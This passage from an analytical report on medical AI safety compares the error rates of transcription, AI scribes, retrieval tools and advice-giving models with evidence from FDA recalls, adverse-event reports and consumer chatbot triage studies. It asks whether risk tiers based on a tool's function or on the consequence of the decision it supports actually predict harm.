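Older speech recognition also made dangerous mistakes. HospiMedica's *Speech recognition alone cannot sustain transcription process* describes a 2018 study of 217 clinical notes in which the software got 7.4% of the words wrong. The researchers judged 5.7% of the errors clinically significant, or about one clinically significant error per 240 words. Most transcription errors change a word instead of adding a sentence. If the software writes "hypotension" instead of "hypertension", the transcript contains almost nothing new but reports low blood pressure instead of high.

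### Summaries and scribe notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) made one of the most detailed counts of errors in AI-written clinical notes. They ran 18 experiments on transcripts of 25 primary care consultations, varying the instructions and workflows, with a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Fifty doctors checked the resulting 450 notes sentence by sentence. Two reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected.

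| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were nine times as common, so the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The percentages obscure this because the hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the much longer transcripts.

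The instructions given to the model made a large difference to the number of errors. With one version, the 25 notes contained 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions. With another, which had the model first break the conversation into a list of facts, there were 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. A third version produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. The first and third versions told the model, among other things, to record important negative findings and always to state whether the patient had drug allergies. All three versions used the same model on the same consultations, and a functional tier would treat them alike despite the difference in errors.

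The best results may be too favorable, since the researchers refined their instructions on the same 25 consultations that they used for the count. Even so, two major errors in 25 notes means that up to 8% of notes had a major error, well above the 2% error rate in the invented example of the routine scribe. Earlier research that Asgari and colleagues cite found an average of one error and four omissions in notes written by humans, close to GPT-4's average of 3.8 omissions.

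Commercial scribes show a similar pattern. Draper, Cox and Lamb-Riddell tested seven of them on recordings of eight standard consultations, and doctors rated the severity of the errors. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors. Hallucinations and factual inaccuracies were rarer but more often clinically serious. The median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one to six across products, and no scribe produced error-free summaries.

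From July to November 2025, Oxford University Hospitals tried four AI scribes with real patients. HTN's *Oxford University Hospitals shares evaluation of ambient voice pilots* (2026) quotes the trust's evaluation report, which covers 398 uses. Staff made 126 edits to correct clinical information, 43 for spelling or grammar, and 24 for hallucinations (about six edits per 100 uses). The scribes had added advice that nobody gave, recorded an extra person as present, and made up growth measurements. Such errors were most common in complex consultations or those with several voices. One of the four products was TORTUS, whose chief executive, Dominic Pimenta, also co-wrote the GPT-4 study.

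The true rate was probably higher than six per 100. In a survey after the pilot, 44.4% of users said they had met at least one hallucination. The 24 logged edits can account for at most 24 users, so if more than 54 people answered the survey, some hallucinations were not logged. The number of uses is also uncertain. Digital Health's *NHS pilot of AI scripting tech reduced admin time* (2026) reports 136 users but only 160 uses, which would make the rate 15 per 100.

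Oxford University Hospitals' public statement, *Successful AVT pilot at OUH shows promising results for staff and patients* (2026), describes consistently accurate records with "only minor edits needed" and does not mention hallucinations. The figures from the evaluation report do not count omissions separately. They also do not grade severity, so an edit that removes an invented companion counts the same as one that removes invented medical advice.

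In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) studied summaries that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote for cancer clinicians from the symptoms, medicines and other data patients had entered in an app. Nineteen people, including clinicians at a London hospital, gave the summaries mostly positive ratings. A second AI model judged 103 summaries and gave 23 less than full marks for faithfulness to the data. One gave the wrong weight, and another described a chemotherapy appointment the patient had already attended as "upcoming".

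The 22% figure includes more than hallucinations. The AI judge also marked summaries down for not naming the patient in every sentence, and it once objected to a date that matched the data except for a missing year. The researchers, who work for the company Careology, do not say what share of the errors could have harmed a patient.

Some summarisers do much worse. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, small models summarised reports of operations to remove clots from the brain's blood vessels after a stroke. Four of them had hallucination rates of 23–25%, and nearly 45% of the hallucinations concerned which side the vessel was on.

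### Two meanings of "retrieval"

People use "retrieval" for two different operations. The allergy tool looks up a record and displays it unchanged. A medical question-answering tool may search journals and guidelines, but a language model then writes an answer from the retrieved passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A doctor may think of both as search, especially when the answer comes with references, but only the lookup belongs in the lowest functional tier.

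A lookup can return the wrong patient's record or an old one, but it doesn't change the text. A RAG tool can find the right passages and still misread them, combine them badly or add a claim that none of them supports. References make these errors easier to catch, but only if the cited sources exist and the reader opens them.

The letter *Generative AI in clinical practice* (Reuter, Philippone and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of errors by NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents the user uploads and links its statements to passages in them. Given 20 papers on children's voice disorders, it counted 16. Asked which papers disagreed with one another, it failed to list them and cited the first document repeatedly. When a document falsely advised that patients should eat rocks, NotebookLM repeated the advice with a citation. The letter gives no error rate, and the tool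 may have improved since early 2025. But the advice about rocks matched its source, so even a perfectly accurate novelty score would not have flagged it.

RAG tools can still be safer than models that answer unaided. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared four widely used clinical RAG tools with 20 general and medical language models on the same requests for specialist advice. The RAG tools had the lowest rates of potentially severe errors and were less affected by irrelevant changes to the wording of a case.

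The sources may not fully explain how well these tools performed. Wu and colleagues suggest that the makers had already given the tools carefully tailored medical instructions, since they did worse when the researchers added their own request for a complete answer. The study also did not check whether the citations supported the advice. Every system was giving advice, so the study did not measure how often a plain lookup returns the wrong record, and the claim that the lowest tier has the fewest errors needs a separate test.

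### Advice from language models

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, NOHARM, is also a large test of generation. It contains 100 cases that resemble real requests from primary care doctors to specialists at Stanford, plus 1,000 variants with irrelevant details changed. For each case, three doctors rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. An action rated 7 or more belonged in a good answer, so leaving it out was an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or less was an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

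In the 2026 results, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test.

The benchmark may overcount omissions, because the automated grader was strict and often penalised a system for leaving an action implied. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. But even if half of the severe omissions were counted unfairly, the rest would still outnumber severe errors of commission by about two to one. The rates apply to a doctor who treats the answer as a complete plan. They may not hold in an emergency department, because the cases were mostly puzzling but not urgent.

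A second benchmark, *IatroBench* (2026), found the same imbalance in six models. Average harm scores for omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while no model scored above 0.61 for commission. GPT-5.2 had one of the lowest scores for commission, at 0.09, but scored 1.13 for omission. A version of Claude Opus graded the answers, and Opus was also among the models tested, so their ranking is less reliable than the imbalance they all share.

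Older models that answered patients directly also made many errors. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) summarises a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four models, including GPT-4o, gave unsafe answers to 5–13% of 222 patient questions.

Some evidence supports a ranking by novelty. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, found that models were rated best for extracting information and for educating patients and carers, and worst for diagnosis and for choosing treatment. The results for extraction and diagnosis fit the ranking, because diagnosis adds much more new content than extraction does. The result for education does not fit, because a model that explains dementia to a family is also writing new text, yet it was rated highly. Task difficulty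 may explain all four results better. Only two of the 11 studies counted hallucinations or errors, and in one of them GPT-4 invented 3 cognitive test scores while LLaMA-2 invented 27.

Two studies of stroke care allow a rough comparison between summarising and recommending. The small models that summarised operation reports hallucinated at rates of 23–25%. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, single models that recommended emergency stroke treatment had an average rate of 33.6%, as expected if errors increase with novelty. But when several AI agents worked together on each recommendation, the rate fell to 20.6%, below that of the summarisers, and omissions fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. The two studies used different models and may have counted hallucinations differently, so the small gap between 20.6% and 23% means little. The larger drop within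 the second study shows that a system's design can affect its error rate as much as its function does.

In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) tested whether extra medical training makes small models safer. Three general models and three with medical training answered 200 real patient questions, and three AI judges scored the answers for risky language, such as telling a patient to stop taking a medicine. The average scores were all between 1.24 and 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 5, so medical training made little difference overall. Two of the medical models gave fewer instructions about high-risk drugs but made more overconfident claims. This shift is less certain than the overall result because the judges agreed least on these two categories, with Krippendorff's alpha at 0.19 and 0.31.

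Doshi also reports almost no correlation (−0.065 across 300 answers) between risky language and hallucination. But the study's "hallucination rate" was the share of essential points, chosen by doctors, that an answer failed to support, which captures missing content at least as much as invented content. If hallucination and danger were unrelated, that would be a serious problem for tiers based on novelty, but this result supports only the narrower claim that an answer can cover the essential points and still give a patient dangerous instructions.

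### How an output can mislead without adding anything

Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommends nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any language model they evaluated. Because recommending nothing involves no novelty, a hospital that tiered advisers by novelty would put the most dangerous one in the lowest tier.

An AI's output can leave out something important without containing anything novel. For example, a patient tells a doctor about a sore knee and mentions taking warfarin, a blood thinner. The AI scribe writes "knee pain for two weeks, wants something stronger than paracetamol". Every word is true and comes from the conversation, but a colleague who reads only the note may prescribe ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding in someone on warfarin. Leaving out the warfarin does not raise the note's novelty score, though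 inventing a harmless detail about the patient's shoes would raise it slightly.

A supporter of functional tiers could measure information lost as well as information added. European device law already does something similar by exempting lossless compression but not summaries. But a summary is supposed to leave things out. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, the average transcript had about 110 sentences and the average note about 29, so most of the conversation had to be left out. The doctors counted a missing sentence as an omission only if it was clinically relevant.

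A fact's relevance depends on the decision someone will use the note to make. Living on the third floor hardly matters when a patient has an ear infection, but it matters a great deal when a team is planning her discharge after a hip operation. An assessor therefore has to know what the reader will use the summary for in order to count omissions, so a novelty measure that includes omissions has to include part of decision consequence.

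Small additions can also do serious harm. Of the 191 hallucinations in the GPT-4 notes, 56 were negations, which mostly appeared in the plan and contradicted the conversation. A note that says "do not restart the blood thinner" when the doctor said to restart it adds two words and reverses the treatment. If errors were ranked by the number of new words, this one would fall below a paragraph of invented small talk.

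Finally, a novelty measure treats the source as correct and complete. In the cancer study, clinicians complained about medication errors in some summaries, but the AI model had never received the information they expected. Other summaries got low ratings because they did not show what period the data covered. A summary can be faithful to an incomplete record and still mislead the clinician about the patient.

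### Which comparisons are fair?

The headline rates seem at first to rise with novelty.

| System | What the researchers counted | Rate | Share judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper transcripts | Clips with an invented phrase | About 1% | 38%, by the content of the words |
| GPT-4 notes | Note sentences with a hallucination | 1.47% | 44% could change care |
| Oxford's four scribes | Hallucination edits per 100 uses | 6 | No grades |
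| Language models and RAG tools giving advice | Cases with a potentially severe error | 2.9–24.6% | All, because only severe errors count |

Much of the rise comes from the difference in units. At 29 sentences per note, a rate of 1.47% means 42 hallucinations per 100 notes. If they were scattered at random, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. Transcription errors also need to be counted per consultation. If a consultation were as long as 50 of the Whisper clips, and each clip had a 1% chance of an invention, the chance of at least one would be about 39%. The 50 is only an assumption, and people with aphasia are not typical patients, but transcription no longer looks clearly safer than summarising when both are measured per consultation.

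The harm scales also differ. A violent phrase in a transcript may be upsetting but clinically irrelevant, while a major error in a GPT-4 note could change treatment without causing severe injury. NOHARM's headline rate counts only severe harm. Multiplying each error rate by its share of harmful errors would therefore give four numbers that measure different things.

Even rates for the same function are hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest rate matches Asgari and colleagues' figure, so quoting it as typical means choosing the most favourable result. Only one of the 30 studies analysed the risk to patients. Most research also takes place outside clinics, as Ferreira and Rosa's review showed.

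Comparisons within one study are much safer, because the cases and graders stay the same. Examples are major omissions versus major hallucinations in the GPT-4 notes, one commercial scribe versus another in the tests by Draper and colleagues, and RAG tools versus other models in NOHARM. They show that omissions are more common than hallucinations and that systems with the same function can differ several-fold. They do not show that errors increase from one function to the next.

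The evidence is more useful for predicting the kinds of errors than the number. Testers should play silence and background noise to a transcriber, look for missing allergies and reversed instructions in a scribe's notes, and check a treatment plan for omitted tests. To estimate the number of errors, they need results from the particular product, preferably from the version the hospital will use.

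A direct test of the novelty claim would compare different tasks on the same consultations. One system would transcribe them, summarise them and suggest a plan for each patient, and a plain lookup tool would fetch the patients' records. The same doctors would then count additions, changes and omissions per consultation and grade the possible harm on one scale. They should also grade notes and plans written by human clinicians, mixed in without labels. This design would measure how many errors there were, but not whether a busy clinician would catch them.

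## Do harm records follow device class?

If regulators rank products well by decision consequence, those in higher classes should do more serious harm when they fail, and those in the lowest class should rarely hurt anyone. Researchers could test this prediction with records of recalls, in which makers remove or correct a faulty product, and with adverse-event reports, which makers, hospitals and patients send to the regulator when something goes wrong.

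Most of the research is American, because the FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The list now has over 1600 devices (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). The FDA has three device classes, from class I (such as tongue depressors) to class III (such as pacemakers). A class III device normally needs premarket approval, for which the maker must run a clinical trial. Most class II devices go through 510(k) clearance, where the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without testing it on patients. A third route, De Novo, is for new products of low or moderate risk that have no equivalent.

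### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall records in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), for a total of 182 recalls.

| Cause given by the maker | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
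| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. AI recalls therefore tend to come early, but this doesn't mean that AI devices are recalled twice as often. Lee and colleagues estimate that 8.2% of AI devices are recalled within five years. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

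Faulty software is a much more common cause of recalls among AI devices than among others. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, attribute 46% of 162 AI recalls to software, compared with 9% for all 510(k) devices. The true share for AI may be higher, because makers were still investigating the causes of another 23%.

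A recall of an AI device does not always involve the AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists the reasons for recalls of 40 devices, including lubricating grease that left marks on head scans and a faulty lock that stopped a machine from scanning. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that makers had recalled 12.1% of AI devices that included hardware but only 2.1% of software-only devices.

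In the same study, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. That figure is probably too low, because it covers only the 43 devices that makers had recalled by August 2024. Many of the 903 devices were new, so any later recalls could not yet appear in the data.

### Nearly every AI device is in one class

None of this shows whether higher classes are more dangerous, because AI devices hardly differ in class. Lin and colleagues studied 691 devices, all listed as class II in FDA records. Three had gone through premarket approval, which is normally for class III, so a few listings may be wrong, but nearly all the devices would still be class II if those were corrected. Ren and colleagues write that risk class and intended function may both affect recalls, and that both still need study.

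Route to market is a rough proxy for device class. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj et al., 2025) reports these figures for the same 903 devices.

| Route | AI devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 877 | 42 (4.8%) |
| De Novo | 22 | 0 |
| Premarket approval | 2 | 1 (50%) |
| Exempt from 510(k) | 2 | 0 |

The 50% recall rate for the most dangerous devices is weak support for the classes because it comes from only two devices, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The absence of recalls among the 22 De Novo devices is only slightly stronger evidence. If their true recall rate were 4.8%, the same as for 510(k) devices, there would still be a 34% chance of seeing no recalls.

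Medical devices as a whole allow a better test. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed 28,556 devices that reached the US market from 2008 to 2017. After accounting for the number of devices and their time on the market, they found that devices cleared through the lighter 510(k) route were less likely to be recalled than those that went through premarket approval. Several earlier researchers had concluded that the 510(k) route lets through more dangerous products because 510(k) devices account for most recalls. In this study, they accounted for about 97% of recalls but also 99% of devices.

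| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Chance of a recall in the most serious category within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

At any given time, a device with premarket approval was 2.7 times as likely as a 510(k) device to have its first recall, and 7.3 times as likely to have its first recall in the most serious category. We would expect this wider gap for the most serious recalls if devices are ranked by consequence.

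This is the best evidence that device classes track danger, but it has three weaknesses as a test of tiers for AI. FDA grades a recall by the harm the fault could cause and classifies devices in much the same way, so the figure of 7.3 partly reflects agreement between two of the agency's own judgements. Devices with premarket approval also get more monitoring after sale, which may uncover faults that would go unnoticed in a wheelchair. Class III also includes implants that can injure a patient by breaking, a danger unrelated to information or decisions.

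### Adverse-event reports

Adverse-event reports should reflect actual harm more closely than recalls do. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions and 9% injuries. Only two described deaths, and neither included a reason to blame the device.

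A blood glucose monitor and a system that identifies microbes account for 594 of the reports (63%). Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98%, but in their own breakdown by product type, the four largest types account for 82%. Either way, most of the reports come from a handful of products. Those products may not be the worst ones, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

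The severity labels are also unreliable. One report labelled as an injury concerned a heart analysis that missed a problem, but the company traced the mistake to a human analyst. A system for monitoring patients' heart rhythms had only two reports, both labelled as malfunctions, although in each case it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. Counting injuries would rank the heart analysis as more dangerous, but the monitoring system might well rank higher if judged by the harm it could have caused.

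Some of the most common AI failures are never reported. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out not to have it, nothing has visibly malfunctioned, because the program allowed a 20% chance of that outcome. The fault shows up only if someone compares predictions with outcomes for many patients. Doctors may also stop using a poor tool without telling anyone.

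The reports reveal little about AI itself. In a newer count, published in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's AI list. Only 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

The same investigation describes a case that seems to isolate the effect of changing a product's function. TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, had been on sale for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021. The FDA had received eight reports about TruDi before the change and has received at least 100 since. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and two patients who had strokes are suing. The surgery was as dangerous before the change as after it, so a ranking by consequence alone would not have predicted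 the increase.

Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but nobody has published the number of operations in each period. A ninefold increase in use could explain the rise without any change in safety. The system's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the AI or the system caused the alleged injuries.

Even the number of incidents is uncertain. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* of summary reports, which let makers combine several incidents. About 11% of these reports were wrongly marked as covering a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 adverse events. The study covers all kinds of device, but AI devices are exposed to a similar problem. Of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 552 were eligible for a programme that lets makers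 group certain malfunctions together, so the number of incidents behind one report can depend on whether the device is eligible.

### Oversight changes the harm it predicts

Even with complete reports and an even spread of device classes, researchers could not validate a tier by counting harms. The extra checks in a high tier should prevent some harms, which lowers the count, but the extra reporting duties raise it. The invented figures below show how the two effects can combine.

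| | Low-tier tool | High-tier tool |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Severe harms if there were no oversight | 100 | 100 |
| Share that oversight prevents | 10% | 80% |
| Severe harms that happen | 90 | 20 |
| Share of those that someone reports | 5% | 50% |
| Reports | 4 or 5 | 10 |

Without oversight, the high-tier tool is ten times as dangerous per use as the low-tier tool, so the tiers are correct. Yet counting harms makes the low-tier tool look 4.5 times as bad as the high-tier tool, while counting reports makes the high-tier tool look about twice as bad. Dividing harms by uses ranks the tools correctly but shrinks the difference from tenfold to about twofold.

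Recall data fit the idea that checks prevent failures, but they don't prove it. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. Ren and colleagues found a weaker link for devices whose public documents didn't mention whether anyone had run a clinical performance study. They estimated a 39% higher rate of recall, with a plausible range from 16% lower to about 3.5 times as high. Careful companies may also both test more and build better products, in which case the link could come from their care rather than the testing.

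The number of uses also complicates comparisons between companies. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. Another explanation is that large companies sell more units to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault. The study has no figures on use that could help distinguish between these explanations.

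Researchers could avoid part of the problem by following one product through a change of class. Britain's new rule for AI scribes created such a change in July 2026, when many summarising tools stopped counting as devices while the software stayed the same. But their makers were also no longer legally required to report serious incidents, so if reports now fall, nobody will be able to tell whether the tools became safer or the makers stopped reporting. A useful comparison would need hospitals to count errors in the same way before and after the change.

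### Five reports about AI scribes

Even before the rule changed, Britain had very few records of harm from scribes. HSJ (2026), a magazine for health service managers, obtained figures from the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report problems with medicines and devices to the MHRA. In the 12 months to the start of May 2026, the scheme received five reports about scribes, which concerned incorrectly recorded information, errors in saving files, and patients' consent.

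Five is very low for tools that family doctors already use widely. In the Oxford University Hospitals trial, staff at a single trust logged 24 edits to remove hallucinations in less than six months. Most such edits would not merit a report to a regulator, since someone caught the mistake, but they show that errors were not rare.

HSJ also found that the Yellow Card website recognised only three of the 23 scribe suppliers registered with NHS England. People could report problems with the other 20 on a separate form, and MHRA added those suppliers to the site after HSJ asked about them. Hugh Harvey, who founded a health technology consultancy, told HSJ that few people know about the scheme and that reporting takes effort. HSSIB, which is now investigating scribes, has similar doubts about incident reporting.

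Five reports could therefore mean five incidents or several thousand. This matters most for tools outside device law, because a low class and an exemption both rest on the belief that a product does little harm. If exempt products also leave few records, that belief is hard to disprove. The allergy tool discussed earlier could show the wrong patient's allergy list for years, and the hospital might record each case only as a doctor's prescribing error.

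The MHRA's 2026 summary of the 761 responses to the British commission's call for evidence reports broad agreement that a one-off approval cannot adequately assess an AI system's performance and risk, so the system also needs continuous monitoring in real use. Monitoring would supply the missing number of uses and could detect errors that nobody thought to report.

Clinical trials do little to fill the gap in the meantime. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 and found only three devices that had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions.

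### Records that include both function and harm

Comparing the two ranking schemes directly would require a dataset that gives each product's technical function, the stakes of the decision, the severity of any harm and the number of uses. None of the recall and adverse-event datasets above has all four. Chen and colleagues' cause categories come closest to describing function, but "software design" covers both a program that misreads a scan and one that opens the wrong file.

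General databases of AI incidents do not solve this. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on press reports from all fields, has one annotation scheme for harms and another for a system's goals, methods and failures. A researcher could in principle combine the two, but the categories do not separate retrieving, transcribing, summarising and generating. Press reports also favour dramatic cases, and the database does not record how often people used each system without trouble.

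The recall descriptions that Lin and colleagues collected show that simple functions fail in regulated products. For at least six of the 40 recalled devices, the example fault involves finding, storing or sending data rather than analysing it. One program could bring up the wrong patient when a doctor compared scans, which is the same kind of mistake as fetching the wrong allergy list. Others lost data, failed to send it properly or logged a blood glucose reading twice. A ranking by output novelty would put these functions at the bottom, yet makers considered the faults serious enough to recall the products. The list doesn't show how common such faults are, because it gives only one example for most devices and leaves out products that never failed.

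Ren and colleagues' results point to a weakness in classifying devices by intended purpose. The most frequently reported problem among the 43 recalled devices was use that differed from what the maker expected, which affected 12 of them. Classes based on intended purpose assume the expected use, so they are least informative about these cases.

### Agreement between assessors

All these studies take FDA's listed class as given, so none of them measures whether two assessors would choose the same class. Ren and colleagues report a high Cohen's kappa of 0.80, but it measures how far two researchers agreed when they independently coded what went wrong in 179 safety notices from European regulators' websites. Agreeing that a notice describes a labelling fault is easier than agreeing on how much harm a product might do, because the fault has already happened and someone has written it down.

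The closest evidence on tiers is still the study of NHS apps, in which assessors had low agreement on NICE's old functional tiers (kappa = 0.32). Assessors who rank by consequence would probably also struggle with apps that have several functions, since each function could support a different decision. They would also have to judge whether a tool informs a decision or drives it.

A fair test of whether assessors agree on device class would use products near the class boundaries, such as a scribe that prepares test orders. If two assessors each put 99% of AI devices in class II and picked the other 1% at random, they would agree on 98% of devices, but their kappa would be zero because chance alone would produce that much agreement. The test would also give each assessor the same description and a working copy of the software, and withhold the maker's own classification.

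## Health uses that no manufacturer declares

FDA's list of AI devices contains only products the agency has authorised for medical use. Many people now make health decisions with products that are on no such list. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which about a third of US adults said they used AI for health information or advice. Of these users, 65% gave speed as a major reason, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026) reports on workshops that Patient Safety Learning ran in Britain in October. Participants described patients who ask chatbots about their symptoms, and some who use them to critique a treatment plan.

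Some of these uses would rank very high on decision consequence if a manufacturer declared them. Someone who asks an AI whether chest pain needs an ambulance may be in a critical situation, with no professional there to question the answer. But no device regulator assesses that consequence unless the manufacturer declares a medical purpose.

Doctors may not find out that a chatbot contributed to an illness. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride, and therefore table salt, from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he switched to sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and other symptoms of bromide poisoning. His doctors learned that he had consulted ChatGPT only after days of treatment, and they could not retrieve the conversation, so nobody can check what he asked. Bromide may have been a reasonable answer to a general question about chemistry.

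A faulty medical device can lead to an adverse-event report. Harm from a chatbot's health advice is harder to trace, because only the company that runs the chatbot can see the conversations, and a user who is wrongly told that a symptom is harmless may never connect a late diagnosis with that advice. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments and audits.

### Chatbots as a first opinion

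Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

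| Share of cases in which | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model, given the full scenario, named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| a relevant condition came up in a participant's chat | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| the participant's final answer included one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop came partly from people leaving out important information, as they did in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The second drop came from how participants chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots offered about 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones.

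The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups did equally badly at choosing an action, with about 43% of answers correct overall. Two chatbot users described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

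These models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but the finding about test methods is likely to hold for longer. In some cases, a model scored above 80% on related medical exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients also did better than real people. An assessor who tested only the model would have missed most of the problem.

OpenAI came closer to declaring a medical use in January 2026, when it launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature for health guidance. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising people to see a doctor within 24–48 hours when they should have gone to an emergency department. That figure comes from 64 responses to only four case descriptions, which covered two conditions, an asthma attack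 and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health never under-triaged.

The test also required the model to choose a letter from A to D and forbade clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tried the same four descriptions on six other models. The models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format and 50% when they answered a patient-style message in free text. But every free-text answer counted as an error advised same-day care, which the graders had to mark as C (24–48 hours) because it fell short of D (the emergency department now). In a separate asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when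 it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people with emergencies would get bad advice.

Ramaswamy and colleagues had another finding that the answer format can't explain. They told ChatGPT Health about a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the description contained only his symptoms and history, all 16 responses displayed a banner with a crisis line. When they added normal blood test results, none of the 16 responses did, although the format was the same and he was in just as much danger.

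*Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Shankar, Lim and Xu, 2026) reviews 27 studies of chatbots used for mental health, covering therapy tools, general-purpose models and companion apps. In 21 of them, researchers reported that chatbots were poor at detecting a crisis, though this count does not measure how often a chatbot misses one. Three randomised trials found that chatbots reduced symptoms such as depression and anxiety.

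### Summaries above the search results

People can also receive AI health advice without choosing to use a chatbot. Google places AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model, above its ordinary search results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026, and overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians.

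For 2,065 of the overviews, the grading criteria included a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews contained at least one such claim. One criterion was to avoid recommending that blood levels be checked every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. The rate for everyday searches may well be lower, because physicians had anticipated these mistakes and the questions were longer than typical searches. An AI model graded the overviews, but it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

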